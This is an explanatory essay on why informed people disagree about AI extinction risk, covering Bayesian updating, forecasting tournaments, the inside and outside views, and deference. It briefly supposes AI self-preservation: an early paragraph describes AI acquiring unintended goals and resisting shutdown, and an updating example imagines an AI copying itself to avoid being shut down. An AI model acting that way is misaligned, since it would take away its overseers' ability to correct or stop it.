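# Inside view, outside view and double crux in debates about AI risk

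## Why people who share the evidence disagree about AI risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) may become more capable than people at most kinds of thinking within this century, and specialists disagree about whether humanity would survive that. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Of two well-informed people who have read much the same papers, one may put the chance that AI will cause such a catastrophe by 2100 at about 20%, and the other at about 0.1%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, found medians close to these in two groups they had recruited because the groups disagreed. Individual researchers' estimates vary more widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who considers the chance effectively zero. ("P(doom)"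 is jargon for this probability.) Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gives about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*.

The person at 20% reasons roughly like this. Companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, and they will probably succeed. Training on examples and feedback gives them only loose control over a system's goals, so it may acquire goals they did not intend. Almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody can switch the system off or take away its resources. If such a system came into conflict with people, people could lose, and governments might not react in time.

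The person at 0.1% may well expect equally capable machines by 2100 but doubt that they would cause extinction. AI might take centuries to far surpass people in everything that matters, including physical abilities, and goals that lead to extinction might be rare. Killing every human, including those in remote places, is hard even for a very capable adversary, and societies that see a danger coming usually act on it. Rosenberg and colleagues list these four points among the main drivers of the dispute.

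Differing moral values seem to play a small part, since both sides would regard extinction as terrible. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments made by prominent optimists and pessimists on one popular podcast, traces the disagreement mainly to different forecasts and different beliefs about cause and effect. Even a 0.1% risk of extinction is not small in human terms. The mathematician Timothy Gowers points out in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation. But someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 20% could reasonably disagree about how much the world should give up to avoid it, so it matters why their estimates are so far apart.

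### Probability as a degree of belief

Risk analysts estimate familiar dangers by counting how often they have happened. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) puts an American's yearly risk of dying in an earthquake at 1 in 9 million. A figure like this rests on a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in the past cases that a forecaster compares with the new one. Those past cases are called the reference class.

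Because there are no past AI catastrophes to count, the probability a person gives for one is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly they expect it given what they know. Someone who puts the probability at 20% is as confident that a catastrophe will happen as they would be of drawing the only black ball from a bag of five at random.

Some people reject such probability estimates altogether. Mellers and colleagues name John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among those who doubted that a unique event can have a probability. Shendruk (2026) makes a related complaint in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. Anthropic's head of alignment science had put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and Shendruk argues that this figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it.

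That is right about the data, but it is a weaker argument for going back to words. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff thought the planned invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success and told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he allegedly took to mean better odds. A number at least lets two people find out that they disagree, as long as nobody mistakes it for a measurement. Irving is similarly cautious about the 50%, "not claiming precision".

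### Odds and updating

Odds make the arithmetic of changing one's mind simple. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4 (0.2 against 0.8), and 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. New evidence multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

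Suppose that an AI system copies itself to another computer to avoid being shut down, and that both people consider this ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. The concerned person's odds of catastrophe rise from 1:4 to 10:4, or from 20% to 71%. The skeptic's odds rise from 1:999 to 10:999, or from 0.1% to about 1%.

Both saw the same evidence, agreed on what it meant and updated correctly, yet the gap between their estimates grew from about 20 percentage points to about 70. The ratio between their estimates fell from 200-fold to about 70-fold, so whether they "converged" depends on which measure is used. It would take three independent pieces of evidence this strong to bring the skeptic to 50%.

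### Conditional probability

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked in a May and June 2026 survey how likely it was that AI would cause a catastrophe before 2100 that killed more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave a conditional probability (the probability of one thing assuming another is true) of 2% if AI progress up to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid.

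Suppose two people accept both figures and, for simplicity, ignore everything between slow and rapid progress. One is 90% sure of rapid progress and arrives at 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2% = 9.2%. The other gives rapid progress only a 10% chance and arrives at 2.8%. Their totals differ about threefold, but they agree on how dangerous AI would be in either case and disagree only about how fast it will progress. Someone who heard only the totals could easily steer them into arguing about the danger instead.

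The same arithmetic limits how people can expect their views to change. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk at 25%, sees a one-in-five chance of some event by 2030, and would drop to 6.2% if it happened. That person must rise to 29.7% if it doesn't happen, because the two figures, weighted by their chances, must average today's 25%. Someone who expects the coming years to be reassuring on balance should already be less worried.

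### Scoring forecasts, and two kinds of forecaster

Once an event settles a forecast, the Brier score shows how far off it was. For a yes-or-no question the score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 stands for "it happened" and 0 for "it did not". Zero is perfect. Mellers and colleagues use a forecaster who gave Bashar al-Assad a 60% chance of remaining president of Syria to the end of 2016:

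- Assad stays: (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16
- Assad falls: (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36

Some contests add up the squares for both possible answers, which doubles each figure. One score is weak evidence of skill, since a careless guess can be lucky, but an average over hundreds of questions begins to separate skill from luck.

Researchers identified superforecasters mainly through forecasting tournaments that a research agency of the US intelligence community funded from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers put probabilities on more than 500 events, from elections to pandemics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of those tournaments, and that the rest earned the title on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. Their skill appears to be real, because they stayed accurate year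 after year, whereas lucky guessers would have fallen back toward the average.

Domain experts are worth consulting for a different reason, their knowledge of the subject. The panel of Murphy and colleagues includes highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Other studies also count people who research existential risk for a living as experts. Their views are harder to interpret, because people who already worry about extinction are more likely to choose that job.

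Superforecasters and experts give similar odds of a serious AI disaster but disagree more about human extinction. In the 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. In a large tournament held in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. That roughly eightfold gap is large, though far smaller than the gap between groups selected for disagreeing.

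Neither record is enough to decide whom to believe. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most of the evidence for skill in this kind of forecasting comes from geopolitical questions that resolved within two years. Ezra Karger, who helped run the 2022 tournament, left two explanations open in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024). The superforecasters may know too little about the topic, or the experts may be biased toward seeing danger.

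### Different routes to the same two numbers

People can disagree about either input to the rule for odds, the old odds or the strength of the evidence. They can also disagree because one has seen evidence that the other has not. The table gives three invented histories, each ending with one person at about 20% and the other at about 0.1%.

| What differs | Concerned person | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
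| Starting point (both multiply their odds by 5) | 1 to 20, becomes 1 to 4 | 1 to 4,995, becomes 1 to 999 |
| Evidence seen (both start at 1 to 999) | has met evidence worth a factor of 250, becomes about 1 to 4 | has not met it, stays at 1 to 999 |
| Weight given to the same arguments and history (both start at 1 to 99) | multiplies by 25, becomes about 1 to 4 | divides by 10, becomes about 1 to 1,000 |

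The final numbers are the same in every row, so comparing them cannot show which history is true. The remedies differ, because a reading list may help the pair in the middle row but would do nothing for the others.

The two sides in the dispute over AI risk started from different parts of the past. Rosenberg and colleagues report that skeptics tended to begin from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, whereas concerned participants began from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived.

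People also differ in the evidence they have seen. Gowers describes the debate as layers, with first objections at the bottom, the standard replies above them, and then replies to those replies. Gowers admits to having argued from the bottom layer until recently. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned. Reading about the risk may cause worry, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about it, so this finding is weaker evidence than it looks.

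Differences in how much weight people give an argument are the hardest to see from outside. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments help anyone to forecast. Two people can know an argument equally well and still disagree about how much that kind of argument should change anyone's view.

A single probability also doesn't show how much the person giving it claims to know. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. Your certainty of a star is 1/6, your certainty of a blank is 2/6, and the remaining 3/6 is ignorance. Asked for the probability of a star, you might answer 1/3, the share of the faces you have seen that have a star. In symbols, *p* = *C* / (*C* + *N*), where *C* is certainty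 that the event will happen, *N* is certainty that it will not, and the remainder, 1 − *C* − *N*, is ignorance.

In the case of AI, someone with *C* = 0.0005 and *N* = 0.4995 would report a 0.1% probability of catastrophe. Someone with the same *C* but *N* = 0.0015 would report 25%. The second estimate is 250 times the first, though both people have the same amount of evidence for catastrophe. They disagree only about the evidence against it, of which the second person claims to have almost none. A high probability can therefore rest on little evidence. Lohn made these values up to show what is possible, and grants that asking experts for such values would still be an attempt to quantify the unknowable.

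### Why waiting does not settle it

Waiting resolves such confusion for most forecasts, because the event either happens or doesn't and someone can then score them. But these forecasts about AI risk run to 2100, long after the decisions they are supposed to inform. Irving expects the basic disagreements to last until it is too late to change course.

Even reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would do little to settle the disagreement. The skeptic gave this outcome a 99.9% chance and the concerned person gave it 80%, so it would favor the skeptic by a factor of only 1.25. An onlooker who had thought the two equally likely to be right would now give the skeptic about a 56% chance of being right. A catastrophe would be far stronger evidence, favoring the concerned person by a factor of 200, but if it caused extinction, nobody would be alive to use that evidence.

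A long series of similar events would solve this problem, but none exists. The series would have to be very long because a forecaster who says 0.1% expects one occurrence in a thousand questions. Karger told Rodriguez that researchers also do not yet know how to elicit reliable forecasts of such improbable events.

As a partial substitute, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* proposes to check whether people who do well on questions that resolve in five to eight years hold systematically different views about long-term existential risk. If they do, that would be a reason to listen to them, but only to the extent that skill at ordinary questions carries over to an event with no precedent.

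The other approach is to examine how people arrive at their numbers, using three tools. The inside view is a prediction based on a model of the particular case's parts, causes and plans. The outside view, in the strict sense, is a prediction based on how a class of similar past cases turned out. A double crux is a question on which two people disagree and whose answer would change both their minds about the larger issue. The term also refers to the method of searching for such a question.

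## The inside view and the outside view in the psychology of prediction

Psychologists drew the distinction between the two views to explain why people predict their own projects so badly. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (1977, published as a paper in 1979) separates what forecasters know about the case at hand from what they know about similar cases. An editor predicting the sales of a new novel knows its author, style and plot, and may also know how many copies novels usually sell. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people rely on the details of the case even when these are sparse and unreliable, and give too little weight to the record of similar cases even when they have it.

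They called these the "internal" and "external" approaches. Dan Lovallo recalls in McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'* that he and Kahneman came up with the current names in about 1993, the year the two men published *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*. That paper argues that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique, so they base forecasts on plans and scenarios and neglect the statistics of the past. People have since used both terms for other contrasts, but the experiments concern the contrast between forecasting from the details of a case and forecasting from the statistics of past cases.

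### The curriculum team

*Beware the ‘inside view’* recounts how Kahneman made the mistake himself. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a high-school curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year they had an outline and a couple of chapters, and he asked everyone to write down how long it would take to submit a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months.

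He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared after reaching the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could not think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated their own team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. By then the ministry's enthusiasm had waned, and nobody ever used the textbook.

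Fox knew the history of the other teams but had never connected it with his own forecast, which had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The others did not dispute his figures. According to the 1993 version of the story, reprinted in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, they quietly dropped the subject. The story is weak evidence, and Kahneman says the accuracy of the outside view in this one case was "surely a fluke".

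Kahneman and Tversky called this kind of error the planning fallacy. People underestimate how long a project will take, even when they have plenty of experience of similar projects running late. This is partly because many things have to go right. A building is finished on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If ten independent hazards each have a 10% chance of causing a delay, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. Planners picture the work going to plan and overlook the combined risk. They may add a safety margin, but it is usually too small because they stay close to their first estimate.

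A forecaster can use the outside view without foreseeing the specific problems that will delay a project. Divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies delayed Kahneman's team, and nobody could have listed them in advance. But other teams presumably had comparable bad luck, and their completion times already included those delays.

### Pulling an estimate toward the average

Kahneman and Tversky also proposed a way to correct an expert's estimate. In their example, an editor predicts how many copies of a book will sell.

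1. Choose a reference class. This could be books by the same author, books on the same topic or all hardcover novels. A broad class gives better statistics, but its members may have less in common with the book in question.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in that class, meaning the average and how widely the results vary. Suppose that books of this type sell 4,000 copies on average.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from what is particular about the case. The editor likes the manuscript and guesses 12,000.
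4. Judge how well such estimates have predicted outcomes. The measure is the correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 if the estimates are useless and 1 if they line up perfectly with the results. An editor without records can ask how often they would correctly pick the better seller of two manuscripts. Doubling that share and subtracting 1 gives a rough value for *ρ*, so an editor who would be right 80% of the time has a *ρ* of about 0.6.
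5. Move the estimate toward the class average accordingly.

corrected estimate = class average + *ρ* × (intuitive estimate − class average)

For this book the result is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. If the editor could do no better than a coin toss at picking the better seller of two books, *ρ* would be 0 and the best guess for every book would be 4,000 copies.

The procedure is meant to counter people's habit of making predictions as extreme as their impressions. An editor who thinks a manuscript is better than 95% of those they see tends to predict that its sales will be in the top 5%. But sales are hard to predict, so many manuscripts that impress an editor this much will sell only moderately well.

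People are also too sure of their estimates. When experimenters asked people for a range with a 98% chance of containing the true figure, the figure typically fell outside it more than 25% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky suggested taking the range for the whole class and multiplying its width by √(1 − *ρ*²), a method that assumes roughly bell-shaped distributions. With a *ρ* of 0.6, the resulting range is 80% as wide as the one for the class, so even a good editor should be quite unsure about any single book.

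An expert might object that the procedure will almost never predict an exceptional outcome. Kahneman and Tversky accepted this, but replied that a fallible forecaster can identify a few exceptional cases only by wrongly predicting that many ordinary cases will be exceptional. This is a good defense of the corrected figure as a best guess. It is less reassuring when one exceptional outcome would matter more than all the others, and they noted that decisions often depend more on the range than on the best estimate.

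They presented the procedure as a suggestion that nobody had yet systematically evaluated. It also helps less with the planning fallacy than one might expect, because *ρ* measures whether someone's estimates are in the right order, and estimates in the right order can still all be far too low.

### What happened to students' plans

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found this pattern. They asked 37 psychology students who were nearing the end of an honors thesis when they would submit it. The 33 who finished while the researchers were keeping records had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. When asked to assume that everything went as poorly as it could, they predicted only 48.6 days. Yet the correlation between best guesses and results was 0.77, so the students who expected to take longer generally did.

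If someone had known the true average in advance and applied the formula to a typical student's guess, the result would have been 55.5 + 0.77 × (33.9 − 55.5), or about 39 days, which is still more than two weeks too early. The formula adjusts guesses that are too far from the average, but it removes only part of an optimism that everyone shares. Correcting shared optimism requires a record of how far past estimates fell short. Adding 64% to each student's guess would have made the average guess correct.

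In another of their experiments, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts were about how the work would go, and only 7% were about past experience. Possible problems came up in 3%.

The researchers then tried to change this. They gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away, and randomly divided them into three groups. One group only predicted when they would finish. Another first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. The third group did the same, but also worked out what date this implied for the new assignment and described how they might come to finish on that date.

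| Before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error in either direction | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 days | 29% |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 days | 38% |
| Recalled it and applied it | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 days | 60% |

Remembering the past made little difference to students' predictions until they had to apply it, much as Fox's knowledge did not help until Kahneman asked the right question. Applying it removed the optimism on average, but individual predictions were no more accurate, because some students were now too pessimistic. It is also unclear how much of the change came from using the past record, because the last group had to imagine events going more slowly, and that alone might have made them more cautious.

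Planning in more detail doesn't seem to make predictions more accurate. LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* summarizes an experiment in which students who visualized where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Students who didn't do this expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, recommends in *Planning Fallacy* asking an experienced outsider how long similar projects have taken. But inexperienced outsiders can overestimate the time needed. In the last experiment by Buehler and colleagues, other students predicted when people in the unprompted group would finish their assignment. These predictions were on average 1.7 days too pessimistic, while those of the people doing the assignment were 1.3 days too optimistic.

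### Reference class forecasting for large projects

Large construction projects run over budget so regularly that planners can correct for it directly. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reports that rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more and roads 20.4% more, with no improvement over the 70 years for which cost data exist. Two rail lines may differ greatly in size or price, but their percentage overruns are easier to compare. Kahneman and Tversky had recommended this change of units, from absolute amounts to percentages, for projects that seem too different to belong to the same reference class.

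The UK Department for Transport hired Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi to turn such records into a procedure, which they called reference class forecasting. They collected a class of finished projects, worked out how often overruns of each size had occurred, and used this to calculate how much a planner should add to a new budget. The class for roads contained 172 projects, of which 80% had overrun by 32% or less. A planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget therefore adds 32%, while one who accepts an even chance adds 15%. For rail, the additions are 57% and 40%.

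Engineers first used these figures in October 2004, when reviewing a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The reviewers instead multiplied the base cost by 1.40, which gave £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget, and by 1.57, which gave £400 million for an 80% chance. They warned that both totals were probably low because the plans were still at an early stage. The method then spread to much bigger projects, including London's £16 billion Crossrail, according to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013).

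The Edinburgh case shows how to apply the method, but it doesn't test whether the corrected forecasts were closer to the eventual costs. The overrun records are strong evidence that unaided estimates are biased. They are weaker evidence about the psychology of prediction, because some promoters may, as Flyvbjerg argues, deliberately understate costs to win funding. Adjusting estimates for past overruns corrects for deliberate understatement as well as honest optimism, but promoters who understate costs on purpose won't want to make the adjustment.

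Planners also resist the method because they think their project is special. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) calls this uniqueness bias and cites research finding that managers of IT projects who saw their project as unique performed significantly worse than others. Some of those projects may have been harder because they really were unusual.

### What the forecasting tournaments add

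The tournaments that produced the superforecasters tested people on wars, elections and treaties, for which there is no ready-made set of similar cases. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues attribute the win to four things: training; teamwork and prediction markets; putting the best forecasters together in elite teams; and better ways of combining individual forecasts.

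The evidence on training comes from a large randomized experiment described in *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016). It ran over four yearly tournaments, each with 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. Some volunteers received less than an hour of training and others received none. The training taught volunteers to look for comparison classes and base rates, and also covered historical trends, averaging independent estimates, statistical models and common biases.

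Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than the control group's, a modest gain. An improvement from 0.20 to 0.18, for instance, is roughly like giving an event that happens a 58% chance instead of 55%. But the gain held up in all four years, and the training took only an hour. Chang and colleagues did not test the parts of the course separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from base rates. The tournaments therefore support teaching the outside view as part of a package, but not relying on it alone.

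### When past cases are a good guide

Kahneman and Lovallo made a much stronger claim, that when people apply both methods with equal intelligence and skill, "the outside view is much more likely to yield ...". The economist Robin Hanson passed this on to a futurist mailing list in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005) and asked whether people overestimate technical change for the same reason that they underestimate deadlines. The question is reasonable, but it applies the outside view far beyond the settings on which its reputation is based.

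Forecasters in those settings could look up the outcomes of many similar cases. Students had handed in dozens of assignments, and the road builders' records gave the budget and the final cost. Forecasters also learned the answer soon, within days for the students and within months for most tournament questions.

Weather forecasters show how much this feedback matters. Most people's ranges are far too narrow, but when meteorologists gave ranges for the next day's temperature, the actual temperature fell outside them about as often as it should have. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that meteorologists see the same patterns repeatedly and soon find out what followed, an advantage few other forecasters have.

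Kahneman and Tversky also described problems with hardly any relevant record, such as predicting in the 1970s when someone would find an effective cure for leukemia. In long-range forecasting the relevant outcomes lie in the future, so a forecaster has to estimate the distribution of outcomes in the class as well as where the case falls within it. Yudkowsky makes a similar objection to Hanson, arguing that one year's Christmas shopping is much more like the last year's than the invention of the internet is like the invention of agriculture. The dispute about which class advanced AI belongs to starts from this difficulty.

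Flyvbjerg thinks the outside view helps most with projects that are new to the people planning them but have been done elsewhere, such as a city's first metro. The planners have no experience to temper their optimism, but many other cities have built metros. He accepts that choosing a reference class is harder for unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss outcomes that have no precedent.

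Tournament questions are also unusually clear. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that the questions' well-defined terms do not reflect how messy real situations are.

### What the inside view adds

The average for a reference class gives the same forecast for every member. Only knowledge of the particular case can distinguish one member from another, and the thesis students knew a good deal about their own cases. The dates they predicted were wrong, but students who predicted earlier dates generally finished earlier.

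The inside view can also show that a case differs from its class. The students with the computer assignment said they usually finished such work about a day before the deadline. This time they finished nearly three days before a one-week deadline and nearly five days before a two-week one, so a forecast based only on their record would have been too pessimistic. They correctly expected to do better than usual, but most of them overestimated by how much.

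Kahneman advises starting from the base rate and then adjusting for what is known about the case. If all you know about a woman is that she lives in New York City, your best guess of her height is the average for women there. If you then learn that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team, you should guess higher.

The rule for odds does the same for a yes-or-no question. Suppose that 10% of comparable heads of government leave office in a given year, which is odds of 1 to 9. A forecaster learns that one of them is seriously ill, and judges that leaders who will leave within the year are three times as likely to be seriously ill as those who will stay. The odds become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. If the forecaster had started from a class of seriously ill leaders, the base rate would already reflect the illness, and adjusting for it would count it twice.

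By the third year, the tournament training taught forecasters to look for comparison classes and also to learn who held power in a country, what they wanted and how its institutions worked. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) found that the more accurate forecasters knew more about politics, were more open-minded and updated their beliefs more often. So a base rate seems most useful to people who keep revising it.

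Forecasters have to judge how far to move from the base rate, and optimism can return at this step. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) states that an unbiased inside view of a construction project should either match the outside view or come with robust and clear evidence of why the project is more or less risky than its class. The tram's reviewers had applied a similar test in 2004. Government guidance allowed a smaller addition for promoters who could show that they had managed their risks unusually well, and the reviewers found little to justify one.

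## What the two terms have come to mean, and when to defer to others

People who argue about AI took the term "outside view" from this research, but they often don't use its method, and they may have no past cases in mind when they appeal to the outside view. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) drew on his memory of hundreds of conversations with dozens of people to list the things that he and others had been doing under that name. The table applies the main ones to "The outside view says this is unlikely," a sentence often heard in debates about whether AI will cause human extinction. The rewritten versions are invented, except for the superforecasters' figure, which comes from the 2022 tournament.

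| What the speaker means | The sentence in plain words | What a listener could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Reference class | "None of the past technologies on my list wiped out humanity." | Which technologies, and why those? |
| Trend extrapolation | "The world has been getting safer for decades, and I expect that to continue." | Why would the trend hold for AI? |
| Expert or popular opinion | "The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and I trust them." | How good are they at questions like this? |
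| Distrust of strange claims | "It sounds like science fiction, and claims like that are usually false." | How often have such claims turned out true? |
| Low prior | "It seemed very improbable to me before I heard any arguments." | Where did that first impression come from? |
| Correction for bias | "People who worry about AI seek each other out, so I lowered my estimate." | By how much, and are there biases the other way? |
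| Averaging several methods | "I tried four methods, and my weighted average came out low." | How did you choose the weights? |

In the strict sense, only the first row is an outside view.

Kokotajlo's list for "inside view" is just as mixed. It includes causal models, which are explicit accounts of the steps that would lead to an outcome (forum writers call them "gears-level models"). It also includes any other kind of model, subject expertise, intuitions from imagining a scenario in detail, and trust in a few people whose judgment the speaker respects. Extrapolating a trend is on this list too, if the speaker argues that this trend is the one that matters. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive is on both lists.

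The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* describes two further uses. Some people contrast the view they reach by their own reasoning with the view they reach after considering other people's opinions. Others contrast a first-person perspective with a third-person one. For example, a depressed patient's behavior might be explained by the patient's own reasons or by brain chemistry.

### Kokotajlo's case against the words

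Kokotajlo thinks people should stop using both terms and name the method they mean. The argument runs as follows:

1. "Outside view" originally meant forecasting from a reference class.
2. That is the method whose success gave the outside view its good name.
3. People now use the term for many other methods. Kokotajlo's impression is that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class.
4. The shared name therefore lends the other methods a reputation that they haven't earned.

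The first premise fits what Kahneman and Lovallo wrote in 1993. The second is mostly right, although the tournaments tested training in base rates only as part of a package. The third is based on one person's memory.

Correcting for bias illustrates the fourth. A road planner who uses reference class forecasting follows Kahneman and Tversky's recommendation by taking the size of the correction from past overruns. Someone who doubles a forecast because "things take longer than people expect" may be right, but departs from that recommendation by choosing the size of the correction by feel, and may have overlooked biases in the other direction.

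Kokotajlo also objects to a method that some people believe the tournaments support: making some outside-view estimates, adding inside-view ones only if you are an expert, and averaging them with weights chosen by intuition. As Kokotajlo summarizes it, Tetlock's advice is to break the question into parts, look for a base rate for each, adjust cautiously, seek out other perspectives and repeat until this stops helping. Breaking a question into parts takes some understanding of how its subject works, so this advice gives non-experts no reason to avoid the inside view.

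Kokotajlo thinks every method on the list is useful for something, including distrust of strange-sounding claims, but wants people to defend each one on its own merits.

### Garfinkel's reply

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, replied in the comments that most of the list does belong together. He uses "outside view" for statistical reasoning, or more loosely for any reasoning that doesn't rely on deduction or a causal model of the subject. Deferring to experts fits this definition because it relies on how often experts are right, and extrapolating a trend fits because it relies on how rarely long-running trends end abruptly. Distrust of strange claims fits too, because it relies on a reference class of similar claims. If a stranger hands you a flyer saying that politicians are hoarding quantum particles that treat cancer, you can dismiss it without knowing any physics, because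 nearly all such flyers are wrong.

Garfinkel also thinks that most intellectuals use these methods too little. Making causal arguments is more satisfying and shows off what a person knows, but people are often bad at it on complex social questions. A statistical method doesn't have to be very reliable to improve on a bad causal argument.

In one of Garfinkel's examples, some people had argued that human-level AI should arrive along with human-level computing power, because AI systems reached roughly the intelligence of insects at about the time computers reached the power of an insect's brain. Garfinkel pointed out that Hans Moravec, Rodney Brooks and Nick Bostrom had all compared AI to insects in the 1990s, and that Bostrom had been describing the computers of the 1970s. If experts keep getting this impression decades apart, it is a poor guide to how close human-level AI is. Another commenter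 doubted that Bostrom's remark was meant seriously, and Garfinkel accepted that it might have been a quip, which weakens a reference class of only three cases.

Garfinkel's definition explains what the methods have in common, but the evidence for them differs. A planner can count how many past projects overran, but nobody has a record of which strange-sounding claims came true. Garfinkel conceded that the forecasting tournaments may provide little evidence about judging claims by how strange they sound, because forecasters there probably almost never did this.

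By the end, the two disagreed less than it first seemed. Both thought that anyone examining a particular forecast should name the method behind it, and Garfinkel agreed that dropping the term might be worthwhile if people really were confusing its meanings. But Garfinkel had rarely seen that confusion and Kokotajlo had seen it often, and neither could settle from personal experience how common it was. Garfinkel preferred a smaller change, saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there are usually several. Garfinkel admitted using "the outside view" in *Is democracy a fad?* (2021) and arguably relying too heavily there on one way of defining a reference class.

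Yudkowsky doubted that a change of vocabulary would help, and predicted that people would start calling whatever they were doing "reference class forecasting". Under the test he proposed, a forecaster is drawing an analogy if the new case differs from the past cases more than those cases differ from one another. A later reviewer of Kokotajlo's post thought a ban went too far and suggested asking people what they mean when they use the term. Kokotajlo called this "very sensible" but stood by the ban.

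### Aumann's agreement theorem

Kokotajlo's outside-view list includes trusting the many, and the inside-view list includes trusting the few, but both are deference. Deferring means moving your estimate toward another estimate because other people hold it. You only need to judge who is likely to be right, without using past cases or a model of AI.

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, in an idealized setting, two people cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

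- Both people have the same prior, meaning that they would give the same probabilities if neither had seen any evidence.
- Both update on what they learn without making mistakes.
- Their current probabilities are common knowledge. Each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

Under these assumptions the two probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence and never show it to each other.

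Suppose two doctors each start at 50% that a drug works. The first sees a result that is four times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't, and moves to 80%. The second sees an independent result that is half as likely if the drug works, and moves to 33%. When they exchange numbers, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was, because each knows the other started at 50%. Both multiply four by one half, get odds of 2 to 1, and arrive at 67%.

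That differs from the midpoint of their estimates, which is about 57%. If each doctor had reached 80% from separate evidence, both should have moved to 94%. Deferring correctly can therefore mean adopting a more extreme estimate than anyone in the conversation started with.

None of the assumptions holds in arguments about AI risk. The skeptics and concerned participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study used different parts of history as their starting points, so they probably didn't share a prior. People also make mistakes and know that others do. Nobody can infer the evidence behind a bare estimate of 20% the way the doctors did. And a figure given in a survey or a podcast is far from common knowledge.

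The theorem is also no guarantee of accuracy. Two people who share a bad prior can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

### How much to trust your own judgment

Real people need a rule for cases in which they can't tell why others disagree. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) proposes a demanding rule, that you should give your own conviction no more weight than anyone else's if they are equally well placed to judge.

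In Lewis's main example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other everything they noticed about a particular tree. Adam still thinks it is 80% likely to be an oak, and Beatrice thinks 40%. An onlooker who knows only this has no reason to favor either and would say 60%. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too, because the fact that an estimate is Adam's own gives him no evidence that it is right, and the same is true for Beatrice. If Adam moved to 60% and then went up a little because the leaves still looked convincing, he would be counting the leaves twice, since his 80% already took them into account.

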